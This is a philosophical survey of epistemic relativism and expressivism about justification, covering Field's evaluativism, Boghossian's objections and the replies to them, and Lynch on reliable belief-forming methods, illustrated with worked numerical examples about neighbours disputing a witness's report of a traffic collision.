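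Marta is torn between two norms. Norm 1 permits people to believe a witness unless they know of a reason for doubt, and Petra knows of none. Norm 2 permits this only if the witness's record is in fact good. Marta gives norm 1 a weight of 0.6 and norm 2 a weight of 0.4. In Field's terms, she has one probability measure over worlds and another over norms. Marta's credence that Petra is justified is the total weight of the combinations of world and norm in which the claim is true.

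| Record | Norm | Weight | Is Petra justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Norm 1 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Yes |
| Good | Norm 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| Bad | Norm 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Bad | Norm 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | No |

The first three rows add up to 0.88. This equals 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, because Petra is justified by either norm if the record is good, and by norm 1 alone if it is bad. Jonas accepts only norm 2, so his credence is 0.7.

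Now suppose that Marta and Jonas look up the record. If it is bad, Marta's credence that Petra was justified falls to 0.6 and Jonas's falls to 0, so the gap between them grows from 0.18 to 0.6. If it is good, both credences rise to 1 and the gap closes. Learning the facts can therefore end their dispute over norms or sharpen it. The expected gap stays at 0.18, since there is a 0.7 chance that the gap will be 0 and a 0.3 chance that it will be 0.6.

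Suppose instead that Jonas gives the two norms the same weights as Marta but thinks the shopkeeper's record is good with probability only 0.25. His credence that Petra is justified is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, which is again 0.7. Yet his dispute with Marta is entirely factual, because once they check the record, both will have credence 1 if it is good and 0.6 if it is not. So we can't tell from someone's confidence that a belief is justified whether he disagrees with us about the facts or about the norms. We have to see whether we still disagree once we agree on the facts.

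It also matters who learns that the record is bad. If Petra herself learns this and still believes the report, norm 1 no longer permits her belief, and Marta and Jonas both say that she is unjustified. Perhaps the best thing they can do is tell her.

Marta's 0.88 isn't the probability of some fact about Petra, because Marta could know every fact about the shopkeeper and Petra and still give norm 1 a weight of 0.6. That weight is more like the state of someone undecided between two plans than a probability that norm 1 is correct, since Field denies that norms are correct in any straightforward sense. The precise numbers are an idealisation. Field notes that giving each person a set of such measures would be somewhat more realistic than giving them a single pair.

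### The comparison with simultaneity

Field compares "justified" with "simultaneous". Suppose that for Marta, on the pavement, the lamps at the two ends of the street change at the same moment. According to special relativity, for the driver of a van moving along the street, the lamp ahead changes slightly before the one behind, though the difference is far too small to notice. Neither is mistaken, because events at a distance from each other are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, and no frame is the true one.

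Before Einstein, nobody knew that simultaneity is relative to a frame of reference, so it is a little puzzling what people meant by "simultaneous". If Newton's word stood for a relation with all the properties he assumed, no such relation exists, and nearly everything people said with the word was false. If it stood for a relation that needs no frame, such as being too far apart for light to travel from one event to the other, some very surprising claims were true. For example, an event on a distant star would have been simultaneous with the births of both Thales and Galileo, which were some two thousand years apart. Field thinks it may be best to say that Newton's word was relative to a frame although Newton didn't know it. In the same way, "justified" can be relative to a norm although most people who use it never think about norms.

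However, Clarke-Doane points out an important difference in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*. Once physicists specify the frame, they have nothing left to argue about. Marta and Jonas may agree that norm 1 permits Petra's belief and norm 2 doesn't, but this doesn't settle which norm to use when they decide what to believe themselves. Clarke-Doane adds that it wouldn't help if everyone used "justified" in the same way, since we could always define a slightly different standard and ask whether to follow that one instead.

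### Why Marta and Jonas still disagree

Field's theory combines relativism with expressivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* treats the two as rivals because only expressivists take claims of justification to express attitudes. Field uses the expressivist element to deal with a familiar problem about disagreement.

If by "justified" each neighbour meant "permitted by the norms I accept", Marta's claim that Petra is justified and Jonas's denial could both be true, and they would be talking past each other. The philosopher James Dreier discusses this problem, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore. Similarly, if you say "It's here" and I say "It's not here" while standing somewhere else, we may both be right. Dreier allows that we can disagree if our conversation settles on an area that includes both of us, but he thinks some of the problem remains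 after all such defences.

Some philosophers accept this result for particular disputes. Bradley (2025), in *Context-sensitive epistemic justification*, argues that normative words contain hidden parameters set by context, and that this dissolves much of the debate over whether justification depends only on what is internal to the believer. This is plausible where people mean different things by "justified", as when Marta was talking about blame and Jonas about the shopkeeper's eyesight, but less so for the dispute about Petra, since the neighbours have spelled out both norms and are still arguing.

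Field thinks the difference lies in how people treat one another's claims. If a friend in another country tells Marta on the phone that it is noon, she counts his remark as correct if it is noon where he is, even though her own clock says ten. But if Jonas says that Petra isn't justified, Marta judges his claim by her own norms and rejects it, although it fits the norm he accepts. She can also call it false, because on Field's view of truth, "What Jonas said is true" would commit her to nothing more than "Petra isn't justified", which she denies.

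Field notes that some vague words work in a similar way. One person says that five million dollars makes you rich, and another says it takes a hundred million. Besides reporting how they use the word, each is pressing a standard on the other. "Reliable enough" seems to me a good candidate for the same treatment.

Still, a difference in policy isn't always a disagreement. If Marta takes sugar in her tea and Jonas doesn't, they have nothing to argue about. Their policies for belief do give them something to argue about, because they judge the same people by them and rely on each other's word. If they have to write a joint letter to the van company's insurer, they will need to decide whether to treat the shopkeeper's report as established. This explains why they argue and why it matters. Anyone who feels that one of them must also be mistaken about Petra will find this explanation inadequate,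 which is a real weakness of the theory.

### "Not correct" and "equally good"

Field doesn't think that norms are all equally good just because none is correct, or that the horoscope reader is doing as well as anyone else. He says that Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, takes views like Field's to imply that no norm is "more correct than any other". Field can't object to this if we read it literally, because he thinks that correctness in the relevant sense doesn't apply to norms at all. But it suggests that the norms are equally good, which doesn't follow. Boghossian has told Field that he no longer stands by his earlier remark that nothing privileges one set of epistemic principles over another.

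Field holds that norms are better or worse relative to goals, and he doubts that there are any best norms. Suppose, for example, that witnesses report on 100 collisions, and that three rules for believing them would have the following results.

| Rule | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share of beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: believe only reports that a second witness confirms | 20 | 1 | 95% |
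| B: believe any witness who was within fifty metres | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| C: believe any witness who was facing the junction | 62 | 18 | 78% |

Rule C is better than rule B for anyone who wants to believe truths and avoid errors, since C leads to more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Rule A is the most reliable, but it misses most of the truths. If an error is, as before, *w* times as bad as a truth is good, A is better than C only when *w* is more than about 2.5. We can't learn what *w* should be from any further information about the collisions.

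Someone who has no settled view about how bad errors are may be unable to rank A against B, or A against C. Field points out that we can't treat this as a tie. If A were exactly as good as both B and C, then B would be as good as C, and it clearly isn't. So an evaluativist can say that some norms are better than others without being able to rank them all.

The rest of Field's view fits better with assessing a policy by the evaluator's goals than by the believer's. If the believer's goals counted, a man who reads horoscopes for comfort might have an excellent policy, and we could not criticize it. Using her own goals, Marta can say that trusting horoscopes is a bad way to form beliefs about accidents, whatever the man wants from them, because it is a bad way to get the truth. She applies her goals to him just as she applies her norms to Petra.

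The question matters less if all inquirers share a goal. Carter and Chrisman discuss Lynch's argument that anyone who inquires is committed to the goodness of believing all and only the truths among the propositions they consider. They reply that we may value truth as part of something more complex, such as knowledge or understanding. Even if Lynch is right, his goal doesn't specify a value for *w*. Marta and Jonas would be equally satisfied if we believed all the truths and no falsehoods, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime.

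### Whether the appraisal binds anyone

When we call someone's belief unreasonable, we usually mean that it is unreasonable whether or not he cares about truth. *Non-Descriptive Relativism* lists this among the things expressivists have to explain, since normative authority doesn't seem to depend on our attitudes.

A norm can apply to people regardless of what they want, even if our accepting the norm depends on what we are like. Suppose that Marta accepts the norm "Don't trust horoscopes, whether or not you care about the truth." If we use this norm to evaluate the horoscope reader in a world where he doesn't care about the truth, it still forbids his belief. But Field can't give us an authority that would remain if nobody accepted any norms. He discusses a similar claim about morality, that it is an objective fact, "out there, independent of us", that one shouldn't kick dogs for fun. He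 doesn't deny that one shouldn't kick dogs, but he thinks this rhetoric is at best one-sided and usually misleading.

Others would prefer to weaken the authority. Allan Hazlett defends convention-relativism, on which epistemic claims describe how things stand relative to a conventional set of epistemic values. "Petra's belief is unjustified" would then be a plain description, and whether she has any reason to care would be a further question. This avoids strange normative facts without bringing in attitudes, but it makes the connection between justification and what to believe look rather loose. Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, observes that we ordinarily treat epistemic evaluation as bearing on what we ought to believe, all things considered, and argues that familiar versions of two popular explanations don't fully vindicate this. Field builds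 in the connection between justification and what to believe, since on his view a claim of justification applies a policy for belief.

Realists may not be much better off. Clarke-Doane argues that if there were facts about what we epistemically ought to believe, there would also be facts about what we ought* to believe, where "ought*" is a similar notion with a slightly different extension. We would still have to decide which to follow. He thinks practical reasoning can settle this even if facts can't, so it doesn't follow that anything goes. The argument assumes that "I ought to believe this, but shall I?" is always a further question, but a realist could say that someone who still asks it after taking everything into account is only confused.

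### The motivation problem

Expressivists say that a judgement of justification is at least partly a conative state, like a desire or an intention, which aims to change the world instead of representing it. Duval and Côté-Bouchard object that conative states motivate, and it is unclear what an epistemic judgement motivates us to do.

The obvious view is that judging that we ought to believe something motivates us to believe it. Marta's judgment that she ought to believe that the van ran the light, for example, would move her to believe it. But if it does so in the way that an intention moves her to raise her arm, she must be able to believe things directly by intending to. Most philosophers deny that we can. If somebody offers Jonas a hundred pounds to believe the shopkeeper, he can't earn the money just by deciding to believe her.

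Perhaps the judgement motivates belief in some looser way, but nobody has explained what that way is, as Duval and Côté-Bouchard note, drawing on Boult and Köhler. Taking an ordinary plan and removing whatever makes it unsuitable for belief doesn't explain what remains. Cognitivists, who take epistemic judgements to be ordinary beliefs, can say that Marta infers one belief from another. Duval and Côté-Bouchard then consider whether epistemic judgements might motivate actions, habits, feelings or other desires instead. They develop what they think is the best expressivist reply, but are undecided about whether it can account for the psychology of epistemic criticism and praise.

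I think this problem is less serious for Field's version than for Gibbard's, because following a rule in Field's sense doesn't require intending to believe anything. People can follow rules for belief much as they follow the grammar of their own language, mostly conforming and noticing when others don't. But this doesn't explain why people who judge that a belief is unreasonable so often give it up. The cognitivists' explanation isn't quite complete either, since "I ought to believe that the van ran the light" doesn't entail that it did.

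### Arguing for the theory

Some critics claim that epistemic expressivism is self-defeating. According to Jonathan Kvanvig, anyone who defends it must claim that it is better justified than its rivals, and so must assume that some claims of justification are true. Carter and Chrisman reply that Field willingly calls such claims true. On his account, calling a claim true is just making the claim again. So he can say his theory is well supported, and in doing so he applies norms he accepts.

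Terence Cuneo objects that expressivists have to leave the practice of giving reasons to state their theory. From outside it, they say that there are no reasons, yet they can't theorise without giving reasons. Lynch raises a related objection about stepping back from our epistemic goals. Carter and Chrisman answer that expressivists never need to step outside, because they can study how people evaluate beliefs while continuing to evaluate beliefs themselves.

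These replies seem right to me as far as consistency is concerned. They also help against Nobis (2004), who thinks in *Truth in Ethics and Epistemology* that it is unacceptable to deny that we can truly believe platitudes like "justified beliefs are better than unjustified beliefs." Field needn't deny this. But the more of the realist's claims he can accept, the harder it is to state what they disagree about, and Carter and Chrisman admit that this is a difficult problem for expressivists generally. Field's answer is that normative words don't express "straightforward" properties, so a lot depends on what "straightforward" means.

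### Whether everyday reasoning changes

Expressivists often say that their theory leaves ordinary judgements as they are, and Carter and Chrisman present epistemic expressivism this way. Field disagrees. In *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* (2018), he argues that whether there are normative facts is closely connected to how we should reason, particularly in response to scepticism.

Suppose a sceptic tells Marta that she can't reasonably trust her eyes until she has shown that they are reliable, which she can't do without using them. An evaluativist treats this as a question about which policy to adopt. Someone who refuses to use any method before validating it will avoid all errors but gain no truths, and hardly anyone's goals would favour that. Some realists also say that Marta may trust her eyes without prior assurance that they are reliable, but Field thinks this position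 is unstable because their realism undermines the reply. If the facts about which methods make belief reasonable are independent of us, it seems fair to ask why our starting points should match them.

Field also thinks his view allows for fundamental changes in how we reason, including our deductive, inductive and perceptual practices. For example, Marta might give norm 1 less weight after finding that it has often led her to believe careless witnesses, although she has to use some norms to find this out.

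It is less clear that Marta and Jonas would argue differently about their thresholds. An evaluativist would tell them to stop looking for the fact that makes eight out of ten enough, and to discuss how a false accusation would harm the driver and how ignoring a true report would harm the cyclist. A realist could recommend the same conversation as the best way to find out where the threshold really is.

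## Relativism about justification and the case against it

Epistemic relativists keep the relativism in Field's theory but drop the expressivism. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian argued that their view cannot be stated coherently, and much of the debate since then concerns whether he attacked the right version.

Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, restates his target as three claims:

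1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
2. If someone's claim that evidence E justifies belief B is to have any chance of being true, we must take it to mean "According to the epistemic system that I accept, E justifies B."
3. There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

I will call the second claim the translation and the third pluralism. Together they go much further than relativism about etiquette. Whether it is polite to slurp your noodles depends on where you are, but only because the rule that you should follow local custom in such matters holds everywhere. The relativists Boghossian has in mind accept no such rule for belief. He finds their motive easy to understand, because it is hard to see how absolute facts about what we ought to believe could be part of the universe,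 or how we could know them.

Relativism also has a political appeal. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, reports Boghossian's view that many academics are unwilling, after colonialism, to call other cultures' ways of knowing inferior. Boghossian replies that if the powerful can't criticise the oppressed because each side has its own standards of knowledge, the oppressed can't criticise the powerful either.

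### Galileo and Bellarmine

The standard example comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Galileo's telescope had revealed thousands of new stars, the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which he took to support Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine warned him not to promote the theory, partly because the Bible says that the sun rises and sets. Rorty asked what shows that Scripture is a bad source of evidence about the heavens. He answered that Galileo won the argument and we have inherited his standards, but no objective standard of rationality made him the winner.

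Boghossian spells out the standards on each side. Galileo accepts these principles:

- Observation: if something looks to you to be so, in suitable conditions, you are prima facie justified in believing it (that is, justified unless you have stronger evidence against it).
- Deduction: if you are justified in believing something, you are justified in believing what fairly obviously follows from it.
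- Induction: if you have often enough seen one kind of event follow another, you are justified in believing that it always will.

Bellarmine adds the principle Revelation, under which people are prima facie justified in believing what the Bible presents as the word of God on certain matters, including the heavens.

If Galileo asks Bellarmine to defend Revelation, Bellarmine can only cite the Bible. This looks like no defence, but Galileo can't defend Observation without looking at things, or Induction without relying on past cases. The relativist argues that because neither man can justify his principles without using them, neither has justified beliefs about absolute facts about justification. The relativist also holds that we could have such beliefs if there were such facts, and concludes that there are none.

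Boghossian rejects the claim that we can't have justified beliefs about these facts. According to Kusch's *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, Boghossian thinks that everyone is entitled to use the epistemic system they find themselves with without first showing that it is correct, since otherwise nobody could begin to reason. We lose this entitlement only if we meet a real, coherent and fundamentally different system whose achievements are impressive enough to make us doubt our own system.

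Boghossian doesn't think that Bellarmine's epistemic system is fundamentally different from Galileo's. Bellarmine reads the Bible with his eyes, relies on induction when he expects it to say the same thing tomorrow, and uses deduction to work out what it implies. He also trusts his eyes when he sees that the moon is half full, so he needs a reason if he lets Scripture overrule them about how the heavens are arranged. Boghossian concludes that it is better to read Bellarmine as thinking that there is ordinary evidence that the Bible is the word of God. Bellarmine and Galileo could then argue about that evidence using principles they share.

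### What Bellarmine shows

The historical Bellarmine seems to have been closer to Galileo than this story suggests. Kusch points out that, contrary to Boghossian's account, Bellarmine did not refuse to look through a telescope. In a letter of 1611 he wrote that he had seen marvellous things concerning the moon and Venus, and asked the mathematicians of the Collegio Romano for their opinion. In 1615 he wrote that if someone truly demonstrated that the earth goes round the sun, the Church would have to say that it had misunderstood the relevant passages in Scripture, but that he doubted there was such a demonstration.

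Kusch therefore prefers a contemporary example, his own disagreement with William Alston. Alston argued that people can perceive God, and that someone to whom God seems to be speaking is prima facie justified in believing that God is. Kusch doesn't accept this principle, but he respects Alston as an epistemologist, finds his system coherent, and sees no way to refute it without assuming his own system. He thinks it natural to conclude that each system is only relatively correct. Boghossian's appeal to entitlement doesn't block this conclusion, because someone can be entitled to use a system without being entitled to think it absolutely correct.

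This distinction seems right, and it weakens Boghossian's defence. But Kusch's respect for Alston could equally lead him to think that one of them is wrong and neither can tell which. In *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, Boghossian (2008) thinks that a serious rival to our most basic principles would probably lead us to scepticism instead of relativism. He also says that the hardest question in his book, and the one he is least sure about, is how to respond to circular justification.

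MacFarlane rejects a different step. Boghossian assumes that we can know fundamental epistemic principles by reflection alone, and that these principles give definite verdicts. MacFarlane thinks that hardly any principles meet both conditions. The principle of induction, for example, is to generalise when we have seen something "often enough", and how often is enough depends on what we know about the world. He cites a case from the statistician I. J. Good in which we know that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't crows. World 1 also has 100 crows, all black. World 2 has 1,000 black crows and one white one. We catch a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in world 2, so the black crow is evidence that not all crows are black. If we began with equal confidence in each world, we should now be about 91 per cent confident that we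 are in world 2.

Boghossian replies that we need to know facts about the birds to apply a principle of induction, but not to know that the principle is correct. We could have worked out what a black crow would be evidence for before we caught one. This is a good answer to the crow case, but the calculation assumed that we began with equal confidence in each world, and nothing in Good's example required that assumption.

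Subjective Bayesians hold that people may begin with any degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability, as long as they update them by Bayes's rule on new evidence. To take invented figures, suppose that what Galileo saw is ten times as likely if Copernicus was right as if he was wrong. If Galileo began at even odds, he ends up at ten to one in favour, or about 91 per cent. If Bellarmine, because of Scripture, began at 99 to one against, he ends up at 99 to ten against, or about 9 per cent. MacFarlane says that a Bayesian can then regard Bellarmine as no less justified than Galileo, given their different starting points.

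Boghossian objects that if people may start anywhere, the craziest beliefs can count as justified. He adds that "You may start anywhere" is itself an absolute norm, and an implausible one. These objections count against the extreme version, but relativists need only say that there is more than one reasonable place to start, and that Galileo and Bellarmine, or Marta and Jonas, started from different ones. Justification would then depend on the person, but this wouldn't be relativism in Boghossian's sense, because it keeps some absolute norms.

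### A system of falsehoods

Boghossian's main argument would stand even if Bellarmine's system were as different from Galileo's as Rorty thought. He considers the natural view that an epistemic system is a set of general propositions about what justifies what, that a claim is true relative to a system if it follows from the system together with the other facts, and that to accept a system is to believe its propositions.

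Relativists can't give these answers. Suppose Marta's system contains the proposition "If a witness is right eight times in ten, her record justifies believing her." The shopkeeper is right eight times in ten, so her record justifies believing her. But relativists say that no such claim is true without qualification. If this conclusion is false and the shopkeeper's record is as stated, the proposition must be false too. Marta's whole system will then consist of falsehoods, and a relativist who knows this can hardly believe the system. Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, asks why we should judge by precepts that are "no better than a tissue of untruth".

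Perhaps claims of justification are incomplete rather than false, like "Tom is taller than…", and become true or false once we specify an epistemic system. But then the general propositions that make up the system are incomplete too, and it is no easier to accept an incomplete proposition than a false one.

The translation also loses the recommendation in claims about justification. When Galileo says that his observations justify Copernicus's theory, he is recommending that we believe it, but "According to the system I accept, these observations justify the theory" only reports what follows from a system. Someone who rejects Genghis Khan's values, for example, can still agree that they permit mass killing for political ends. The words "I accept" don't restore the recommendation, because they only add a fact about the speaker, and we can always tell him to reconsider what he accepts.

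### Neta's self-referring systems

In his reply, *In Defense of Epistemic Relativism* (2007), Ram Neta rejects the inference from "no claim of justification is absolutely true" to "every epistemic system consists of untrue propositions". He proposes that each proposition in a system refers to the system it belongs to, as in "According to this very system, a record of eight in ten justifies belief." That proposition is true because the system includes it, and it doesn't commit anyone to an absolute truth about what such a record justifies.

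Boghossian answers that this makes it too easy for a proposition to be true. "According to this very system, horoscopes justify beliefs about accidents" is true for the same reason, and so is a proposition that permits us to believe both that the van ran the light and that it didn't. If accepting a system means believing its propositions, relativists should accept all of these systems at once. Neta has no explanation of why anyone would choose one over the others.

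Neta also argues that his view can't be incoherent because a similar view about grammar is plainly true. A string of sounds is grammatical only according to a particular grammar, yet speakers still treat the rules as binding. Boghossian replies that bare sounds can't be grammatical at all. If someone pushes a piece of wood from one place to another, we can't ask whether the move was valid until we know what game, if any, they were playing. Even if Neta could answer this, the comparison wouldn't show how to choose between systems that are all true by definition.

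### Rosen's commands

Gideon Rosen, in a 2007 paper also called *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, thinks relativism is coherent even if there is little reason to believe it. He keeps the incomplete propositions but denies that accepting a system requires believing it. In his view, someone who accepts a system commits herself to commands of the form "If you have evidence like this, believe that." Accepting a command doesn't require believing it, so it doesn't matter that commands aren't true.

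Boghossian had already raised three objections to systems made of commands. One is that many claims of justification permit a belief without requiring it, whereas a command always requires something. Rosen suggests the command "Believe it or suspend judgement." Boghossian replies that suspending judgement means considering a question and declining to answer it. But if Petra is merely permitted to believe the report about the van, she does nothing wrong if she never thinks about the van.

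Boghossian also asks what makes a command epistemic rather than moral or prudential. Rosen answers that a person holds an epistemic command on the grounds that following it leads to truth, and is committed to dropping it if she finds that it doesn't. Boghossian raises three objections. First, children have epistemic systems but probably have no such commitments about their own rules. Second, "committed" seems to mean "rationally committed", which looks like the absolute notion that relativists wanted to avoid. Third, if people hold epistemic commands because they are reliable, we can call a command correct when it is reliable and incorrect when it isn't. Relativists would then have to give up pluralism, the claim that no system is more correct than another.

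The last objection is about normative force. Rosen admits that a report of what a system implies isn't normative in itself, but he proposes that anyone who accepts a command has a reason to obey it. Boghossian replies that accepting a command to rid the world of fair-haired men gives no one a reason to do so. Rosen's fallback is that we must either do what we are committed to or give up the commitment. This is more plausible, but someone could satisfy it by dropping an epistemic command whenever it became inconvenient.

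### Judging by a standard

Wright thinks relativists should never have accepted the translation. Judging by a standard means applying it, which is different from judging what it requires. Jonas can agree that Petra is justified by Marta's standard and still judge that she isn't justified. Wright's relativist therefore keeps the claim "Petra is justified", instead of replacing it with a report about a system, and says that it is true by some standards and false by others.

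Boghossian isn't convinced this helps. He takes relativism to be a claim about what facts there are, not about what our words mean. Simultaneity was relative to a frame of reference before Einstein discovered this, although nobody then used the word that way. He also doubts that Wright's version explains disagreement. Suppose "It is raining" expresses the same proposition everywhere but is true in some places and false in others. If I say it in New York and you deny it in Chicago, we still don't disagree.

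He does accept Wright's main conclusion that relative truth adds nothing of value here. Suppose Marta is considering a new standard for witnesses, which her present standards neither require nor forbid. Relativists say that she is free to adopt it. To adopt it is to accept it as true, but if "true" means "required by the standards I now accept", the new standard isn't true, and she has no such freedom. So relativists need another notion of truth for standards. They could use a thin one, on which calling a standard true is just endorsing it. But then they can use the same notion for "Petra is justified", and they don't need relative truth. Wright thinks this leaves the idea that reason doesn't force our basic standards on us, which philosophers had long discussed without talking about relative truth.

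Kusch defends the translation in a modified form. He thinks that ordinary people take no side on whether their system is the only valid one. On his view, their claims are incomplete only because they leave out this philosophical point, which nobody needs to settle to accept a principle. Relativists then add that the system is one of many, and replace "justified" with the single predicate "justified-by-our-system", much as physicists replaced "moves" with "moves relative to this frame". Kusch accounts for normative force separately, by extending to epistemic words an idea from moral relativists such as Gilbert Harman, that we sometimes use moral words to express approval of a code.

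This answers the complaint that relativists only report what systems imply. It does so by adding the expressivism that Field also relies on, which rather supports Wright's view that the relativism was not the important part of the account.

### Whether the objections reach norms as policies

Field treats norms as policies, so some of these objections don't apply to his view. A policy is neither true nor false, so a set of policies can't be a set of falsehoods. Field also doesn't have to explain how anyone can believe an incomplete proposition. In his theory, Marta judges Petra by a norm and doesn't merely report what the norm implies, so the objection about missing normative force doesn't apply in its original form.

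The objection about permission is also less serious for policies than for commands. A library's policy can let people borrow ten books without requiring anyone to borrow one. Field evaluates "Petra may believe it" and "Petra must believe it" separately relative to each norm, so he can allow for norms that permit a belief without requiring it.

Wright briefly raises another worry about commands. Telling someone to accept that a belief is justified usually means telling her to accept the belief. If this makes justification relative, it might make everything relative, including whether the van ran the light. Field can avoid this because, in his theory, a claim about the van depends only on the world, while a claim of justification also depends on a norm. Marta's policies determine what she believes about the van, but they don't affect whether it ran the light.

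Two objections still apply. First, if accepting the command to rid the world of fair-haired men gives nobody a reason to obey it, then adopting a bad policy for belief gives nobody a reason to believe what it recommends. Second, Field can criticise the policy by his own norms and goals, but he can't point to an authority that everyone must recognise.

Boghossian also makes a point about reliability. If Marta and Jonas both accept policies for belief because they want the truth, one policy may in fact serve this purpose worse than the other. Someone who trusts horoscopes for this reason has made a mistake, even if policies are neither true nor false. Field can accept this, since he thinks that norms can be better or worse for given goals. He can still weigh reliability against the number of truths a method yields. That is a kind of pluralism, but it still allows us to criticize astrology as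 a way of finding the truth.

### Ashton's overlapping frameworks

Ashton (2019), in *Rethinking Epistemic Relativism*, asks what relativism would look like if relativists designed it to meet the usual objections. One of the oldest is that relativists can't recommend their own view. If it is justified absolutely, it is false, and if it is justified only by their own system, nobody else has a reason to accept it. Boghossian himself thinks this objection fails, because relativists may share a system with the people they are talking to. Ashton requires that they share one.

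She also requires that each person have access to several frameworks, which are roughly what Boghossian calls epistemic systems. Some belong to pursuits such as history, some to roles such as being a parent, and some to a person's experience of privilege or oppression. Everyone also shares a broad framework simply by being a rational agent. Suppose Jonas is a parent and a local councillor. As a councillor he relies on accident statistics to decide which junctions are dangerous, and as a parent he knows of near misses that nobody reported. He can use what he has learned in one role to revise how he judges in the other.

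Ashton admits that justification is still circular in the end, but people can correct their frameworks, and she thinks this is the main thing we wanted from non-circular justification. She answers Boghossian's question about accepting a system by saying that our basic principles constitute rationality, so it is confused to ask whether accepting them is rational. People accept Observation simply by acting in accordance with it.

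This picture is more realistic than one of two men who have no standards in common, but its weakness is the framework that everyone shares. If that framework is rich enough to show that astrology is a bad guide to accidents, it looks very much like an absolute standard. If it isn't, a consistent astrologer may be beyond criticism, at least if he shares no other relevant framework with us. Ashton thinks such cases are rare, and that a little humility may be appropriate when they occur. She presents her view as a sketch and doesn't try to defend it.

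### The dispute of June 2026

In 2026 Boghossian co-wrote a "Report on the State of the Humanities and Humanistic Social Science". The report criticised scholars who treat knowledge as political, and called the intellectual case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". It cited *Fear of Knowledge* and Thomas Nagel's *The Last Word*.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at the University of Chicago who had refereed Boghossian's book, thought this was an overstatement. In a blog post, *Apparently Anthony Appiah has not read Carnap*, and a letter to *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, he named three philosophers whose views the report had ignored. Rudolf Carnap held that we need a linguistic framework to ask whether chairs exist, and that we choose frameworks on practical grounds. Quine wrote that physical objects and Homer's gods differ in their epistemological footing only in degree,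 though he believed only in the objects. Field denies that epistemic norms are, in any straightforward sense, correct or incorrect.

These examples vary in strength. Leiter says that it takes a few more steps to get from Carnap to relativism about justification, and that there may be ways to block them. Field is a much better example, since he calls his own view a kind of relativism. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who also co-wrote the report, told the *Chronicle* that Field would "collapse in shock" to hear that he had made epistemic reasons relative to political ones, but Leiter hadn't said that Field did this.

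Boghossian replied that the report targeted a much narrower claim, that our standards for knowledge always rest on political or moral ones. He added that using "pragmatic" to mean "political" in places may have been unwise. Leiter, in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, accepted that this made Carnap, Quine and Field irrelevant.

The clarification helps the report, but it also means that "relativism about knowledge" was a misleading name for its target. The three claims in *Fear of Knowledge* don't mention politics, and the case against them is separate from the case against politicised scholarship. Nor is the case against the three claims overwhelming if it is meant to cover views like Field's. Boghossian agrees with Wright that relative truth adds nothing to older views on which there are no facts about justification, but this doesn't refute those views. Leiter makes a more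 modest point. People can agree, whatever they think about epistemic norms, that scholars corrupt a field if they let their politics determine its conclusions in advance.

The philosopher Jason Stanley raised a separate problem, which the clarification doesn't remove. He is known for defending pragmatic encroachment, the view that how much evidence we need depends partly on the practical stakes. The shopkeeper's word about the van may be enough if a mistake would only waste a few minutes of someone's time, but we may need the camera footage if the driver could lose his licence. In a message that Leiter published, Stanley argues that this view has political consequences, because scholars would need especially good evidence before publishing claims that seriously affect people's lives, such as the claim that "woman" is a biological concept or the claims of scientific racism. He says that he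 isn't endorsing this conclusion, only pointing out that it follows.

The threshold from the first section, *w*/(1 + *w*), can illustrate this, where *w* is how bad an error is compared with the value of a truth. If the practical consequences of an error also count and raise *w* from 2 to 19, the threshold rises from two thirds to 95 per cent.

Pragmatic encroachment isn't relativism in Boghossian's sense, because there could be an absolute fact about how much evidence each situation requires. Nor does it allow people to believe whatever suits their politics, since higher stakes don't change which side the evidence supports. Higher stakes can also raise the amount of evidence needed on both sides. A false belief that the van ran the light could lead to the driver losing his licence, and a false belief that it didn't could lead to the cyclist losing her compensation. But someone has to judge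 how bad each mistake would be, and two editors could disagree about that even if they agreed about the evidence and what would happen to everyone affected.

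## The case that justification is an objective matter

People who think that justification is objective can grant that everyone judges from a particular perspective. Lynch agrees with Almagro that our histories and identities make some narratives appealing to us, but he denies that being rational from our own perspective is the only kind of rationality that matters.

### Lynch on reliable methods

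One story about the junction blames the ten collisions on the parcel depot, and the other blames the council. Suppose Nadia believes the depot story because of police collision reports. Tom believes the council story because he read it in a neighbourhood chat group, where the posts that make people angriest go to the top. The group has never misled him about roadworks or bin collections, so he has some reason to trust it. Lynch could call both Nadia and Tom subjectively justified. But an infuriating story would go to the top of the group whether or not it was true, while police reports tend to mention speeding more often when drivers really were speeding. Nadia's method is a better guide to the truth than Tom's, and would be even if nobody in the street had noticed.

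This is a comparison, so it avoids the neighbours' trouble over how much reliability is enough. It doesn't guarantee that the better-supported narrative is true, because sometimes both sides are mostly wrong, as Lynch points out.

Lynch also distinguishes reasons for belief from reasons of self-interest. If all of Tom's friends blame the council, he could lose his friends and his sense of who he is by giving up the story. Lynch would say that keeping the belief can be practically rational for Tom even though it is epistemically irrational.

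Almagro worries that talk of unreliable methods portrays one side as "bad knowers". He thinks polarization is a social phenomenon, and that who crafts divisive narratives, and why, matters more than which citizens reason badly. Lynch agrees about ordinary people, since all of us reason worse than we like to think. But he makes an exception for powerful people, such as a health secretary who rejects the science on vaccines. Lynch thinks we should blame him both morally and epistemically, because hundreds of millions of people depend on him. Almagro accepts this.

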